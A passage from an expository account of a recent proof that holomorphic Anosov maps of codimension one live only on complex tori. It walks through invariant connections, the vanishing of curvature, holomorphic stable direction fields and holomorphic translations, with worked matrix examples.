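Their construction attaches several copies of the twisted C² to each point of B. With two copies, the map sends a pair of vectors (v₁, v₂) over the same point to (2v₁ + v₂, v₁ + v₂), using the familiar matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The entries are whole numbers, so the map preserves the lattice over every point of B, however the lattices vary. It is holomorphic for the same reason as in the standard case. The resulting space has complex dimension 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. With a single copy, the corresponding maps multiply by a whole number. Multiplying by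 2, for example, stretches vectors but is not one-to-one on the torus, so the construction gives no examples in dimension three. More copies and extra factors give examples in every dimension from five up.

These maps are not Anosov, since the example leaves every point of B in place. But they show that a non-standard complex structure is compatible with strong stretching and shrinking in most directions. Any proof that Anosov maps exclude such structures therefore has to use their lack of neutral directions.

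In the paper of June 2026, Zhang settled the conjecture for maps whose conjugacy to an algebraic model is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes distances by at most a fixed factor in either direction. This holds in every codimension and for all infra-nilmanifolds. A bi-Lipschitz map h has a derivative at almost every point, so it can carry multiplication by i over to the algebraic model N, where it becomes a matrix J(x) at almost every point x. Since f is holomorphic, J has to be compatible with the algebraic map A:

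J(Ax) = DA · J(x) · (DA)⁻¹.

An Anosov map A mixes the points of N so thoroughly that this equation holds only if J is constant, meaning the same at every point up to translation in the group. The complex structure is then standard, and a regularity theorem for differential equations implies that h is smooth and in fact biholomorphic. But the Franks–Manning theorem gives only a Hölder conjugacy, which may not be bi-Lipschitz, as the bent map shows. In the same paper, Zhang listed as open whether a complex manifold that has a holomorphic Anosov map and is diffeomorphic to a torus of complex dimension three or more must be a complex torus.

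### The two gaps in dimension three

The first gap was that Theorem B assumed a dense orbit. Without one, a holomorphic Anosov map might have existed on a threefold that was not even homeomorphic to a torus. Cantat's theorem ruled this out only for projective manifolds.

The second gap was the stable direction field. Proposition 2.2 showed that the unstable field is holomorphic, but the stable field was only known to be Hölder continuous. Xu and Zhang named this kind of regularity as a major obstacle to proving the conjecture. Even showing that both fields are holomorphic would not have completed the proof, because Cantat's argument from holomorphic fields to a torus again required a projective manifold.

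Neither Ghys nor Cantat knew of a holomorphic Anosov map with a direction field that was not holomorphic. Zhang has since shown that neither field is holomorphic for the map in complex dimension six mentioned in the first section, which has three stable and three unstable complex dimensions. A proof in dimension three therefore could not rely on a general theorem that the fields are always holomorphic, and had to use codimension one. Zhang's proof uses it for both gaps, first with coordinates on the stable leaves that make every holonomy along the unstable leaves linear, and then with an estimate showing that the stable field is holomorphic.

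## First part of the proof: the space has the shape of a torus

Zhang closes the first gap with Theorem 1.1, which is Ghys's Theorem B without the dense orbit:

*Let f be a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact complex manifold X of complex dimension d ≥ 2, and suppose that the stable directions have complex dimension one. Then X is homeomorphic to a torus of real dimension 2d, and f is topologically conjugate to a hyperbolic automorphism of that torus.*

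Ghys had already settled d = 2, so we can assume d is at least 3. The hard part is to show that sliding along unstable leaves carries all of one stable leaf onto all of another. Ghys needed the dense orbit only for this step. Zhang instead finds coordinates on the stable leaves in which sliding is multiplication by a complex number, which extends from a small disc to the entire plane. Most of the work goes into building these coordinates from a connection, a tool of differential geometry.

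### The line bundle

At each point x of X, we count two tangent vectors as the same if they differ by an unstable vector. The tangent space has d complex dimensions and the unstable vectors form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions, so the tangent vectors counted this way form a copy of C. These copies, one for each point, together form a line bundle, which Zhang calls L. Each copy is called a fibre of L.

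For the matrix M of the first section, two vectors count as the same when the expression

ℓ(v) = v₁ + 0.755v₂ + 0.570v₃

has the same value on both, because ℓ is zero exactly on the unstable vectors. This value is the label of a point in the fibre. Substituting Mv for v gives ℓ(Mv) = 0.755ℓ(v), so M acts on the fibres by shrinking them.

Each element of L comes from exactly one stable vector. The proof uses L rather than the stable directions themselves because it needs derivatives, and at this stage the stable direction field is only known to be Hölder continuous. L is a holomorphic line bundle because the unstable field is holomorphic, by Ghys's Proposition 2.2.

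Since fⁿ (the map f applied n times) takes unstable vectors to unstable vectors, it takes each fibre of L to another fibre. It multiplies lengths in the fibre at x by |Qₙ(x)|, which is at most Cτⁿ for some τ below 1. Here and below, C is a constant that does not depend on x or n, and its value may change from line to line.

### A rule for comparing fibres

The fibres over two neighbouring points are separate copies of C, with no given correspondence between their elements. A connection supplies one by specifying, for every direction at x, how to carry an element of the fibre over x a tiny step in that direction. Many such steps carry the element along a path.

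The result can depend on the path. On a globe, we can carry an arrow from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back up to the pole, without turning it relative to the surface. The arrow comes back rotated by 90 degrees. Curvature measures this effect for very small loops. A connection with zero curvature is called flat, and carrying an element around a small loop then brings it back unchanged.

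Because the unstable field is holomorphic, every point has a neighbourhood with holomorphic coordinates (z, w₁, …, w_{d−1}) in which z is constant on each unstable leaf. Let e be the element of L that the unit vector in the z direction represents. A connection ∇ is then determined by a formula

∇e = A ⊗ e,

where A assigns to each direction the rate at which e changes, as judged by the connection, when we move that way.

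Zhang only uses connections that meet two conditions. They must fit the holomorphic structure of L, which rules out any term in A that involves complex conjugates. They must also agree with sliding along an unstable leaf. An element of L describes a tiny step from one unstable leaf to a neighbouring one, and sliding it along the first leaf keeps it pointing at the same neighbour. This standard rule is called the Bott partial connection, and *Holonomy and Integrability of p-Closed Foliations* (2026) also uses it, in algebraic geometry. The connection is "partial" because it does not define how to move across the leaves.

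Together, the two conditions mean that A = a dz for a single function a. Since z is constant along each unstable leaf, e does not change along the leaf. The function a measures how e changes from leaf to leaf.

Zhang builds a first connection ∇₀ of this kind by covering X with finitely many patches, taking a = 0 on each, and blending the results with smooth weights that add up to 1. The patches and weights are arbitrary, and so far ∇₀ is unrelated to f.

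### Making the rule invariant

The map f turns any connection ∇ into another, the pullback f\*∇. To compare the fibres at two neighbouring points using f\*∇, we apply f, compare the fibres at the image points using ∇, and carry the result back. The pullback meets the same two conditions, because f is holomorphic and maps unstable leaves to unstable leaves. We start from ∇₀ and pull back n times to get a connection ∇ₙ.

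Let α be the difference between ∇₁ and ∇₀. The two connections agree along unstable leaves, so α is zero on unstable vectors. The difference between ∇ₙ₊₁ and ∇ₙ, applied to a tangent vector v, is what we get by pushing v forward with fⁿ and then applying α. Write v as the sum of a stable and an unstable vector. The unstable part may have grown enormously, but α is zero on it. The stable part has shrunk to at most Cτⁿ times its length. Hence

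|∇ₙ₊₁ − ∇ₙ| ≤ Cτⁿ at every point of X.

Since 1 + τ + τ² + … has a finite sum, the connections ∇ₙ converge uniformly to a limit ∇. The second condition matters because if ∇₀ differed from its pullback along the unstable leaves, the difference could grow at every step.

Pulling back by f shifts the sequence by one place, so f\*∇ = ∇. The connection ∇ is the only invariant continuous connection that meets the two conditions. If there were another, the difference β between the two would equal its pullback under every fⁿ. The size of β would then be at most Cτⁿ times itself for every n. Since Cτⁿ tends to 0, β must be zero.

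A contraction in one complex variable shows the mechanism with numbers. The map g(z) = z/(2 + z) fixes 0 and has derivative 1/2 there. It has no unstable directions, but the calculation across the leaves is the same. Pulling back replaces the function a by

a(g(z))·g′(z) + g″(z)/g′(z).

If we start from a = 0, the values at z = 0 after one, two and three steps are −1, −1.5 and −1.75. Each change is half the one before, so the values tend to −2. The functions themselves converge to a(z) = −2/(1 + z).

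### Why the curvature vanishes

The connections ∇ₙ converge, but that does not control their curvature, which depends on their derivatives. For example, the functions sin(n²x)/n converge uniformly to zero while their derivatives, n·cos(n²x), get larger and larger. Zhang's volume argument for zero curvature is the main new idea in this part of the proof.

The curvature Rₙ of ∇ₙ takes two tangent vectors at x and gives the effect of carrying an element of L around the small parallelogram that they span. Since ∇ₙ is a pullback, we can compute Rₙ by pushing both vectors forward with fⁿ and applying the curvature of ∇₀ to them. In the coordinates above, the curvature is da ∧ dz. The factor dz depends only on the class of a vector in L, and fⁿ shrinks this class by |Qₙ(x)|. The factor da depends on the whole vector, which may grow as much as fⁿ can stretch anything. Write Uₙ(x) for the derivative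 of fⁿ restricted to the unstable directions and ‖Uₙ(x)‖ for its largest stretching factor. Then

|Rₙ(x)|² ≤ C·|Qₙ(x)|²·‖Uₙ(x)‖².

One factor on the right shrinks and the other grows. The Anosov condition does not determine which effect is larger, so the growth may outweigh the shrinking at some points. At those points fⁿ also expands volume, but it cannot do so everywhere.

Let Jₙ(x) be the factor by which fⁿ multiplies volume near x, its Jacobian. A complex-linear map that stretches one complex direction by r multiplies area there by r², so

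Jₙ(x) = |Qₙ(x)|²·|det Uₙ(x)|².

The determinant's modulus is the product of the d − 1 stretching factors of Uₙ(x) in suitable perpendicular directions (its singular values). The largest factor is ‖Uₙ(x)‖. Each of the other d − 2 is at least λⁿ/C, where λ is greater than 1, because f stretches every unstable direction. So |det Uₙ(x)| is at least ‖Uₙ(x)‖ times λ⁽ᵈ⁻²⁾ⁿ, up to a constant, and the bound on the curvature becomes

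|Rₙ(x)|² ≤ C·λ⁻²⁽ᵈ⁻²⁾ⁿ·Jₙ(x).

The integral of Jₙ over X is the volume of the image fⁿ(X), which equals the volume of X for every n. The integral of |Rₙ|² is therefore at most C·λ⁻²⁽ᵈ⁻²⁾ⁿ times a fixed number, so it tends to zero as n grows. The map does not have to preserve volume for this, because the average of Jₙ over X is always 1, even if Jₙ is very large at some points and very small at others.

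With d = 3 and λ = 1.151, the rate for M, the factor λ⁻²ⁿ is about 0.06 at n = 10 and 0.0036 at n = 20. These values give only the rate that the argument guarantees, up to the unknown constant C, for a map with this much stretching and an arbitrary starting connection ∇₀. M itself does not need the estimate, because ℓ labels the fibres in the same way at every point of the torus. The connection that identifies elements with equal labels is invariant under M and has zero curvature from the start.

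For d = 2 the exponent is zero and the factor is 1 for every n, so the argument does not show that the curvature is zero. A surface has only one unstable complex direction, and its stretching accounts for all of the unstable growth in volume. In dimension three and higher, at least one more unstable direction also stretches, which adds to the volume but not to the bound on the curvature. This extra growth forces the curvature to be zero.

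The average of |Rₙ|² tends to zero, but its value at each point might not, and the limit ∇ might not be differentiable. Zhang therefore works with derivatives in the weak sense, or sense of distributions. On any patch, let Aₙ be the form of the connection ∇ₙ and A the form of ∇. Rather than differentiating A directly, Zhang multiplies it by a smooth test function, integrates, and moves the derivative onto the test function. The forms Aₙ converge uniformly to A, and their derivatives Rₙ tend to zero on average. Both limits still hold after integrating against a test function, so the weak derivative of A is zero.

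In particular, the function a in A = a dz satisfies the Cauchy–Riemann equations in the weak sense. By a classical theorem, a continuous function that satisfies these equations weakly is holomorphic. So a has ordinary derivatives, and da ∧ dz = 0 means that it depends on z alone. The limit connection is therefore flat. It is also holomorphic, although Zhang built it from a ∇₀ that was only smooth.

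### Coordinates on the stable leaves

Flatness means that, over a small patch, we can carry a nonzero element of one fibre to all the others and get the same result by any path. This gives the fibres over the patch a common unit σ. There is a holomorphic function t on the patch such that a tiny step in any direction changes t by the number of units of σ in that step's class in L. The function t solves t″/t′ = a, with derivatives taken in z.

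For the contraction g, where a = −2/(1 + z), a solution is t = z/(1 + z). In this coordinate, g multiplies t by 1/2. For example, g sends z = 1 to z = 1/3, and t falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

In general, t is constant on each unstable piece of the patch and serves as a coordinate on each stable piece. The only freedom is to multiply σ by a constant and to add a constant to t, so any two such coordinates are related by t → ct + b. Since ∇ is invariant, f also takes the form ct + b when we use such a coordinate before and after applying it. We can remove the freedom at a point x by setting

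u(p) = (t(p) − t(x))/B,

where B is the derivative of t at x along the stable leaf. Then u is zero at x and has derivative 1 there, and the constants b and c no longer matter. (Strictly, u takes values in the stable tangent line at x, which is a copy of C.)

So far u is defined only near x. To extend it to a distant point p on the same stable leaf, we apply f enough times, say n, that fⁿ(p) is close to fⁿ(x). We then take the coordinate of fⁿ(p) measured from fⁿ(x) and divide it by the factor by which fⁿ multiplies stable vectors at x. A larger n gives the same result, because f acts as a multiplication in these coordinates. Every complex number v is the coordinate of some point on the leaf. For large n, v times the factor for fⁿ is small enough to be the coordinate of a point near fⁿ(x), and running f backwards n times takes that point to one with coordinate v. No two points share a coordinate,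 because their images under fⁿ would then share one too, and for large n both images are close to fⁿ(x), where the coordinate is one-to-one. So u identifies the entire stable leaf with the complex plane.

Such coordinates were already known to exist. *Normal forms on contracting foliations* (2016) traces them to Anatole Katok and James Lewis, who constructed them for leaves of one real dimension under the name non-stationary linearization, "non-stationary" because the multiplying factor varies from point to point. *Non-stationary normal forms for contracting extensions* (2020) gives a general theorem for leaves of higher dimension, including the uniqueness of the coordinates. For holomorphic Anosov maps, Ghys had constructed them in Proposition 3.1. He considered all second-order descriptions of coordinates on the leaves and showed that f, run in the right direction, brings any two of them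 closer, so exactly one is invariant.

Earlier work also obtained coordinates from a connection. According to *Normal forms on contracting foliations*, Renato Feres found an invariant generalised connection that, if smooth, can be used to recover normal forms. For maps that preserve a symplectic form, *Symplecto-rigidity and bootstrap for Anosov symplectomorphisms and contact Anosov flows* (2026) recovers the linear coordinates from a connection due to Masahiko Kanai.

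By uniqueness, Zhang's coordinates on each leaf are the same as Ghys's, up to z → az + b. But Zhang learns more about how the coordinates on different leaves fit together. Ghys built them one leaf at a time and knew only that they varied continuously from leaf to leaf. The function t covers many stable leaves at once and is constant along the unstable ones.

### Sliding becomes multiplication

Let x and y be nearby points on the same unstable leaf, and let h be the holonomy that slides points from the stable leaf through x to the stable leaf through y. Let u be the coordinate centred at x, as above, and let v be the coordinate centred at y, so that v(q) = (t(q) − t(y))/B′, where B′ is the derivative of t at y along the stable leaf through y.

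A point that slides along an unstable leaf keeps its value of t, so t(h(p)) = t(p). For the same reason, t(y) = t(x). Therefore

v(h(p)) = (t(p) − t(x))/B′ = (B/B′)·u(p).

In these coordinates, sliding is multiplication by the complex number B/B′.

Ghys had proved a weaker result in Proposition 4.1, that sliding is a Möbius map, with a much longer argument. He used the Schwarzian derivative, a combination of the first three derivatives that is zero exactly for Möbius maps. He cut the manifold into small boxes and, for each box, took the set of Schwarzian values that arise from sliding from one side to the other. He used the diameters of these sets to build a measure that the dynamics preserve, then showed that this measure is zero using a topological fact about covering a region with small sets. The argument needs no dense orbit, but it cannot show that sliding is linear, because the Schwarzian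 derivative is zero for every Möbius map, linear or not.

A similar limitation appears in recent work on flows, where time runs continuously instead of in steps. In *On global rigidity of transversely holomorphic Anosov flows*, Abouanass (2025) finds affine coordinates on leaves of complex dimension one, but assumes a dense orbit to prove that the holonomies are Möbius.

### From small discs to whole leaves

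The difference between Möbius and linear maps matters when a large disc has to slide a long way. Suppose sliding for a time s sends z to z/(1 − sz). A disc of radius 1/2 around 0 would stay bounded from s = 0 to s = 1, but a disc of radius 2 would not, because the point z = 2 would go to infinity at s = 1/2. If sliding instead sends z to c(s)·z, where c(s) is continuous and never zero, a disc of radius R around 0 becomes a disc of radius |c(s)|·R, which is always finite.

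Zhang turns this into a proof by adapting Ghys's Lemma 5.1. Take a disc D of any radius around x in its stable leaf, and a path in the unstable leaf from x to y, parametrized by s from 0 to 1. Let s₀ be the last time up to which the whole disc can slide. Before s₀, sliding is multiplication by a number c(s), the derivative of the sliding map at x. This derivative is defined along the entire path because x itself follows the path. As s approaches s₀, every point of D therefore approaches a definite position at a finite distance, so the disc can also slide to s₀ itself. Its image there is again a compact disc, which has room to slide a little further, so s₀ cannot be less than 1.

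So the disc can slide all the way to the leaf through y. Since its radius was arbitrary, sliding is defined on the whole stable leaf, where it is still a multiplication in the coordinates u and v. Multiplication by a nonzero number maps the plane one-to-one onto itself, so sliding maps one stable leaf one-to-one onto the other. The multiplication by c(s) replaces the invariant measure that Ghys used.

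### The torus

For the rest of the proof, Zhang cites Ghys, whose remaining steps don't use the dense orbit. In the universal cover of X, each stable leaf meets every unstable leaf exactly once. The points of any one stable leaf, which is a copy of C, therefore correspond one-to-one to the unstable leaves. Each unstable leaf has the shape of ordinary Euclidean space, so the universal cover can be shrunk continuously to a point.

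Each symmetry that rolls the cover up into X acts on this list by a map z → az + b. Ghys's fixed-point argument for surfaces also works here because the unstable leaves in X are simply connected (every loop in a leaf can be shrunk to a point within it). So a = 1, and every symmetry acts as a translation.

Translations commute, and repeating a translation other than the identity never gives the identity. The symmetries therefore form a group like Zᵏ, the grid of whole-number points in k dimensions. Because the cover is also shrinkable, X has the homotopy type of a k-dimensional torus. Since X is a compact manifold of real dimension 2d, k must be 2d.

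For M, the list of unstable leaves is the set of values of ℓ. Moving by one unit, or by i, in each of the three coordinates of C³ translates the list by

1, 0.755, 0.570, i, 0.755i and 0.570i.

The exact values of these six numbers satisfy no whole-number relation, so they generate a copy of Z⁶ inside the translations of a plane. Their whole-number combinations come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. The group forms a lattice only when it acts on the six-dimensional cover.

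The topological theorem that Ghys used then shows that X is homeomorphic to a torus, and the Franks–Manning theorem shows that f is topologically conjugate to a hyperbolic automorphism of the torus. So f has a dense orbit, and the assumption in Ghys's Theorem B did not exclude any maps.

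## Second part of the proof: the complex structure is the standard one

Theorem 1.1 gives a continuous change of coordinates that turns f into a matrix acting on a real torus, but it does not determine how multiplication by i acts in those coordinates. On a complex torus Cⁿ/Λ, multiplication by i is given by the same matrix at every point. For the square torus C/Z[i], this matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). For the torus of a triangular lattice, with coordinates that count steps along two sides of a triangle, it has rows (−0.577, −1.155) and (1.155, 0.577). A complex structure on a torus is standard if suitable coordinates make its matrix constant. The twisted tori of Blanchard and Sommese have no such coordinates.

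Zhang first shows that the direction fields are holomorphic, which is Theorem 1.3:

*Let f be a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact complex manifold X, and suppose that the stable directions have complex dimension one. Then the stable and unstable direction fields are both holomorphic.*

Ghys had already proved this for the unstable field in every dimension and for both fields on surfaces, so only the stable field in complex dimension d at least 3 remains.

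### Why Ghys's method does not reach the stable field

Ghys's argument for the unstable field works because, on leaves of one complex dimension, f only rotates and rescales small shapes. Sliding along unstable leaves then preserves angles and orientation, and in one complex dimension any map that does so is holomorphic.

Sliding along stable leaves connects unstable leaves, which have at least two complex dimensions when d is at least 3. To approximate this slide, we would run f forwards k times, which draws the points of a stable leaf together, then cross to the neighbouring unstable leaf and run f back k times. Suppose f stretches one unstable direction by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 2, and the crossing tilts the first direction slightly towards the second. Running f back k times shrinks the first direction by a factor of 3ᵏ but the tilt by only 2ᵏ, so the relative tilt grows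 by a factor of 1.5ᵏ, or about 58 after ten steps. The initial tilt from the crossing gets smaller as k grows, but perhaps not fast enough to offset this growth.

Even if the slide preserved all angles, it might not be holomorphic. For example, the map (z₁, z₂) → (z̄₁, z̄₂) preserves lengths, angles and orientation on C² but is not holomorphic.

Zhang therefore chooses one vector in each stable line, instead of measuring distortion, and shows that the resulting vector field satisfies the Cauchy–Riemann equations. To choose the vectors consistently, he measures them with a holomorphic 1-form θ.

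### The form θ

A 1-form assigns a complex number to every tangent vector. Zhang constructs a closed holomorphic 1-form θ on X that is zero exactly on the unstable vectors and satisfies

f\*θ = μθ, for a constant μ with 0 < |μ| < 1.

In other words, pushing a vector forward with f multiplies its θ-value by μ.

By Theorem 1.1, a homeomorphism H from the universal cover of X to a real vector space V of dimension 2d conjugates a lift F of f to a matrix A. Since A fixes 0, F fixes the point p = H⁻¹(0) and maps the stable leaf S through p to itself. The coordinate from the first part of the proof identifies S with C and p with 0, and in this coordinate F acts on S as multiplication by a number μ.

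The unstable leaf through any point x of the cover meets S exactly once. Let q(x) be the coordinate of the meeting point. The function q is holomorphic because the unstable direction field is, and q(F(x)) = μq(x).

X is the quotient of the cover by a group of symmetries. As in the first part of the proof, these symmetries act on the set of unstable leaves by translations, so each one changes q by a constant. The differential dq is therefore unchanged and gives the form θ on X, although q itself does not give a function on X.

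For the matrix M of the first section, q is the expression ℓ from the first part of the proof, and

θ = dz₁ + 0.755dz₂ + 0.570dz₃.

M multiplies θ by μ = 0.755, its stable eigenvalue.

By Catanese's test, a threefold with the cohomology ring of a torus is a complex torus if it has three independent closed holomorphic 1-forms. The form θ is one such form, but it is not enough on its own, because the twisted threefolds of Blanchard and Sommese also have one, which comes from the differential dz on the base torus B.

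### A vector field along the stable leaves

At each point x, let e(x) be the stable vector with θ(e(x)) = 1. This defines a continuous vector field e, and the stable direction field is holomorphic exactly when e is. For M, e is the constant vector (0.755, 1, 0.570)/1.834 = (0.411, 0.545, 0.311).

Zhang approximates e by smooth fields. He starts with any smooth field e₀ that satisfies θ(e₀) = 1, whether or not its vectors are stable, and sets

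eₙ(x) = μⁿ · (Dfⁿ)⁻¹ e₀(fⁿ(x)).

So eₙ(x) is the vector of e₀ at the point fⁿ(x), carried back to x and multiplied by μⁿ.

Applying the same procedure to e gives back e, because f multiplies θ-values by μ. The procedure therefore turns e₀ − e into eₙ − e. Since θ is 1 on both e₀ and e, it is 0 on their difference, so e₀ − e is an unstable vector at every point. Carrying it back n steps shrinks it, and the factor μⁿ shrinks it further, so eₙ converges to e uniformly on X.

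For M, we can start from the constant field e₀ = (1, 0, 0), which is not stable. Applying the inverse matrix ten times gives (7, 9, 5). Multiplying by μ¹⁰, which is 0.0601, gives e₁₀ = (0.421, 0.541, 0.300), within about 0.015 of e.

Uniform convergence is not enough to make e holomorphic, because a uniform limit of smooth fields may not even have derivatives. The proof also has to control the antiholomorphic derivative, which for a function g of z = x + iy is

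∂̄g = ½(∂g/∂x + i·∂g/∂y).

The derivative ∂̄g is 0 for g = z² and 1 for g = z̄, and the Cauchy–Riemann equations are equivalent to ∂̄g = 0. For a vector field in several variables, we take this derivative of every component with respect to every variable.

### The mean-square estimate

Because f is holomorphic, differentiating the formula for eₙ gives

∂̄eₙ(x) = μⁿ · (Dfⁿ)⁻¹ ∘ (∂̄e₀)(fⁿ(x)) ∘ D̄fⁿ,

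where D̄fⁿ is the complex conjugate of the derivative of fⁿ at x. This last factor appears because the formula evaluates e₀ at fⁿ(x), and it can be as large as the greatest stretching factor ‖Uₙ(x)‖ of fⁿ in the unstable directions, up to a constant. The middle factor stays bounded because e₀ is smooth and X is compact.

Since θ is holomorphic, applying ∂̄ to both sides of θ(e₀) = 1 gives θ(∂̄e₀) = 0, so the values of ∂̄e₀ are unstable vectors, which (Dfⁿ)⁻¹ shrinks. If they had a stable component, (Dfⁿ)⁻¹ would enlarge it by a factor of |μ|⁻ⁿ and cancel the factor μⁿ, leaving nothing to offset the growth of D̄fⁿ.

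Let mₙ(x) be the smallest factor by which fⁿ stretches an unstable vector at x. Then

|∂̄eₙ(x)| ≤ C·|μ|ⁿ·‖Uₙ(x)‖ / mₙ(x).

The ratio of the largest to the smallest stretching factor is the same distortion that Ghys's method cannot control. Here this ratio is multiplied by |μ|ⁿ.

For M, this factor is enough by itself. An example is e₀ = e + cos(2πx₁)·w, where x₁ is the real part of z₁ and w is the unstable vector (−1.325, 1, 1). In eₙ, the cosine is steeper by a factor of about 1.151ⁿ, and the vector it multiplies has shrunk by about the same factor. These effects cancel up to a bounded factor, leaving 0.755ⁿ, which is about 0.06 after ten steps.

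For a general f, the bound can grow at some points. Suppose that f has a fixed point where it multiplies the stable direction by μ = 0.4 and two unstable directions by 5 and 1.1. The bound there grows by a factor of 0.4 × 5/1.1, or about 1.8, at each step. But f also expands volume at that point, by a factor of (0.4 × 5 × 1.1)², or 4.84. The volume argument from the first part of the proof therefore applies again. With Jₙ(x) for the factor by which fⁿ multiplies volume near x, and λ > 1 for a lower bound on the rate of unstable stretching, it gives

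|∂̄eₙ(x)|² ≤ C·λ⁻²ⁿ·Jₙ(x).

Since Jₙ has average 1 over X, the mean square of ∂̄eₙ is at most a constant times λ⁻²ⁿ and tends to zero. (Theorem A implies that the fixed point in this example cannot exist. The eigenvalues of a torus automorphism have moduli whose product is 1, and here the product is 2.2. But the proof cannot use this in advance.)

This estimate would work with a single unstable direction, because (Dfⁿ)⁻¹ contributes the factor 1/mₙ(x), whereas the curvature estimate in the first part needed a second unstable direction to produce any decay.

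The fields eₙ converge to e uniformly, and their antiholomorphic derivatives tend to zero on average. So e satisfies the Cauchy–Riemann equations in the weak sense, that is, after integration against test functions. A continuous field with this property is holomorphic, by the same classical theorem that Zhang applied to the connection. This completes the proof of Theorem 1.3.

### Splitting a lattice translation

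With both direction fields holomorphic, Theorem 1.2 settles the complex structure:

*Let f be a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact complex manifold X. Suppose that X is homeomorphic to a torus and that the stable and unstable direction fields are holomorphic. Then X is a complex torus, and a biholomorphic map turns f into a holomorphic automorphism of that torus.*

This theorem does not assume codimension one. Cantat also started from two holomorphic direction fields, but his algebraic methods work only when X is projective. Zhang instead assumes that X has the shape of a torus and uses the translations of that torus. In codimension one, Theorem 1.1 proves that X has this shape.

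For each vector v in V, let Φᵥ be the map of the universal cover that becomes translation by v in the coordinates given by H:

Φᵥ = H⁻¹ ∘ (translation by v) ∘ H.

If v belongs to the lattice Γ of the real torus, Φᵥ is one of the symmetries of the cover that we quotient by to get X, so it is holomorphic. For any other v, we only know so far that Φᵥ is continuous, because H is. The aim is to show that every Φᵥ is holomorphic, so that all translations preserve the complex structure.

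Each lattice vector γ is the sum of a stable part γˢ and an unstable part γᵘ. For M, the stable part is θ(γ)·e. For example,

(1, 0, 0) = (0.411, 0.545, 0.311) + (0.589, −0.545, −0.311).

Neither part is a lattice vector, so translation by either one moves the points of the torus, although translation by their sum does not.

To see that each part acts holomorphically, let U be the unstable leaf through p in the universal cover. Each point x of the cover corresponds to a pair (s, u), where the unstable leaf through x meets S at s and the stable leaf through x meets U at u. The point s depends holomorphically on x because the unstable direction field is holomorphic, and u does too by Theorem 1.3. The cover is therefore the product S × U as a complex manifold, not just as a topological space.

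The symmetry Φ_γ maps leaves to leaves, so it acts on the two coordinates separately:

(s, u) → (ρ(s), σ(u)).

Both ρ and σ are holomorphic because Φ_γ is. In the coordinates given by H, ρ is translation by γˢ and σ is translation by γᵘ. The map that translates only by γˢ is therefore

(s, u) → (ρ(s), u),

which is holomorphic. In the same way, (s, u) → (s, σ(u)) shows that translation by γᵘ is holomorphic.

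### From the lattice to every translation

The stable parts of lattice vectors are dense in the stable subspace Vˢ, and their unstable parts are dense in the unstable subspace Vᵘ. This follows from the standard fact that every stable leaf and every unstable leaf of a hyperbolic torus automorphism is dense in the torus.

For M, we can check the stable case by hand. Applying M to a lattice vector gives another lattice vector and multiplies its θ-value by 0.755. Starting from (1, 0, 0), fourteen applications give (−3, 4, 0), whose θ-value is −3 + 4 × 0.75488, or about 0.0195. The lattice also contains i times this vector, so it contains all sums of whole-number multiples of the two. The θ-values of these sums form a square grid in the plane with spacing 0.0195. Another fourteen applications reduce the spacing to 0.00038, and further applications make the grid as fine as we like.

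For any vector a in Vˢ, there are lattice vectors whose stable parts tend to a. The corresponding holomorphic maps of the cover converge to Φₐ uniformly on every compact set, so Φₐ is also holomorphic. The same holds for the inverse maps, so Φₐ is biholomorphic. The same argument works for any vector b in Vᵘ. Every v in V is a sum a + b, and Φᵥ is the composition of Φₐ and Φ_b, so every Φᵥ is biholomorphic.

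A uniform limit of smooth real maps need not be smooth. For example, the smooth functions √(x² + 1/n) converge uniformly to |x|, which has no derivative at 0. The same problem occurs for the bent map on the real torus from the first section. Its leaves are real curves, and by a classical result that Ghys recalls, sliding along them is continuously differentiable. The stable and unstable parts of the lattice translations are therefore continuously differentiable too, but some of their limits are not differentiable. If all the limits were, the continuous change of coordinates to the matrix would also be differentiable, and the different stretching factors at the corner rule that out.

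The density of the leaves is also essential. In the five-dimensional example of Xu and Zhang, a partially hyperbolic map acts on a twisted torus and fixes every point of the base torus B. Its stable and unstable leaves lie inside the four-dimensional tori over the points of B. Translations within those tori are holomorphic, but their limits never move a point from one torus to another, so they give no information about the complex structure across B, the direction in which the structure twists.

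In codimension one, following the field e for a complex time t corresponds to translating by a stable vector, since both keep a point on its stable leaf and add t to q. Since e is holomorphic, these motions are too. They allow a shortcut that Zhang does not use. The stable leaves are dense in the torus, so combinations of stable and lattice translations alone come arbitrarily close to every translation. But e exists only when the stable directions have complex dimension one, while Zhang's argument works for stable and unstable directions of any dimension.

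### From continuous to smooth

Each Φᵥ is now holomorphic, but H might still have no derivative, and without one it cannot carry multiplication by i from X to V. The inverse of H satisfies

H⁻¹(v) = Φᵥ(p),

so we need to know how Φᵥ(p) varies with v. The smoothness of each separate map Φᵥ, as a function of the point it acts on, does not show this.

A 1946 theorem of Salomon Bochner and Deane Montgomery fills the gap. It applies to a locally compact group that acts continuously on a connected smooth manifold, where each element acts by a smooth map and only the identity fixes every point. Such a group is a Lie group, and its action is smooth in the group element and the point together. Here the group is V under addition, acting on the cover through the maps Φᵥ, so H⁻¹ is smooth.

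The derivative of H⁻¹ at 0 is also invertible. If it sent some nonzero vector w to zero, the point Φ_{tw}(p) would have zero velocity at every real t, not only at t = 0, because the maps Φ_v combine like translations. The point would therefore stay at p, but translation by a nonzero vector moves every point. The same reasoning applies at every other point of V, so H is smooth as well.

In the June 2026 paper, Zhang needed this regularity beforehand. He either assumed that the conjugacy was bi-Lipschitz or, for certain groups of commuting maps, deduced its smoothness from a theorem of Federico Rodriguez Hertz and Zhiren Wang. In the new proof, the conjugacy only has to be continuous at the start, and its smoothness follows from the holomorphic translations.

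Let J₀ be multiplication by i on X, carried over to V by H. Every translation preserves J₀, so J₀ is the same matrix at every point. With this J₀, V is a copy of C^d on which Γ acts by translations, and X is the complex torus C^d/Γ. Since F is holomorphic, A commutes with J₀, so A is a complex matrix.

The theorem does not determine which complex torus X is. The entries of M are whole numbers, so M acts on (C/L)³ for any lattice L in the plane. For example, the square and triangular lattices give topologically conjugate maps, but the two complex tori are not isomorphic, even though both complex structures are standard.

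### Theorem A

It is enough to prove the theorem for a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism f of codimension one whose stable directions have complex dimension one. If the unstable directions have complex dimension one instead, we can replace f by its inverse, because a biholomorphic map that turns f⁻¹ into a matrix A also turns f into A⁻¹.

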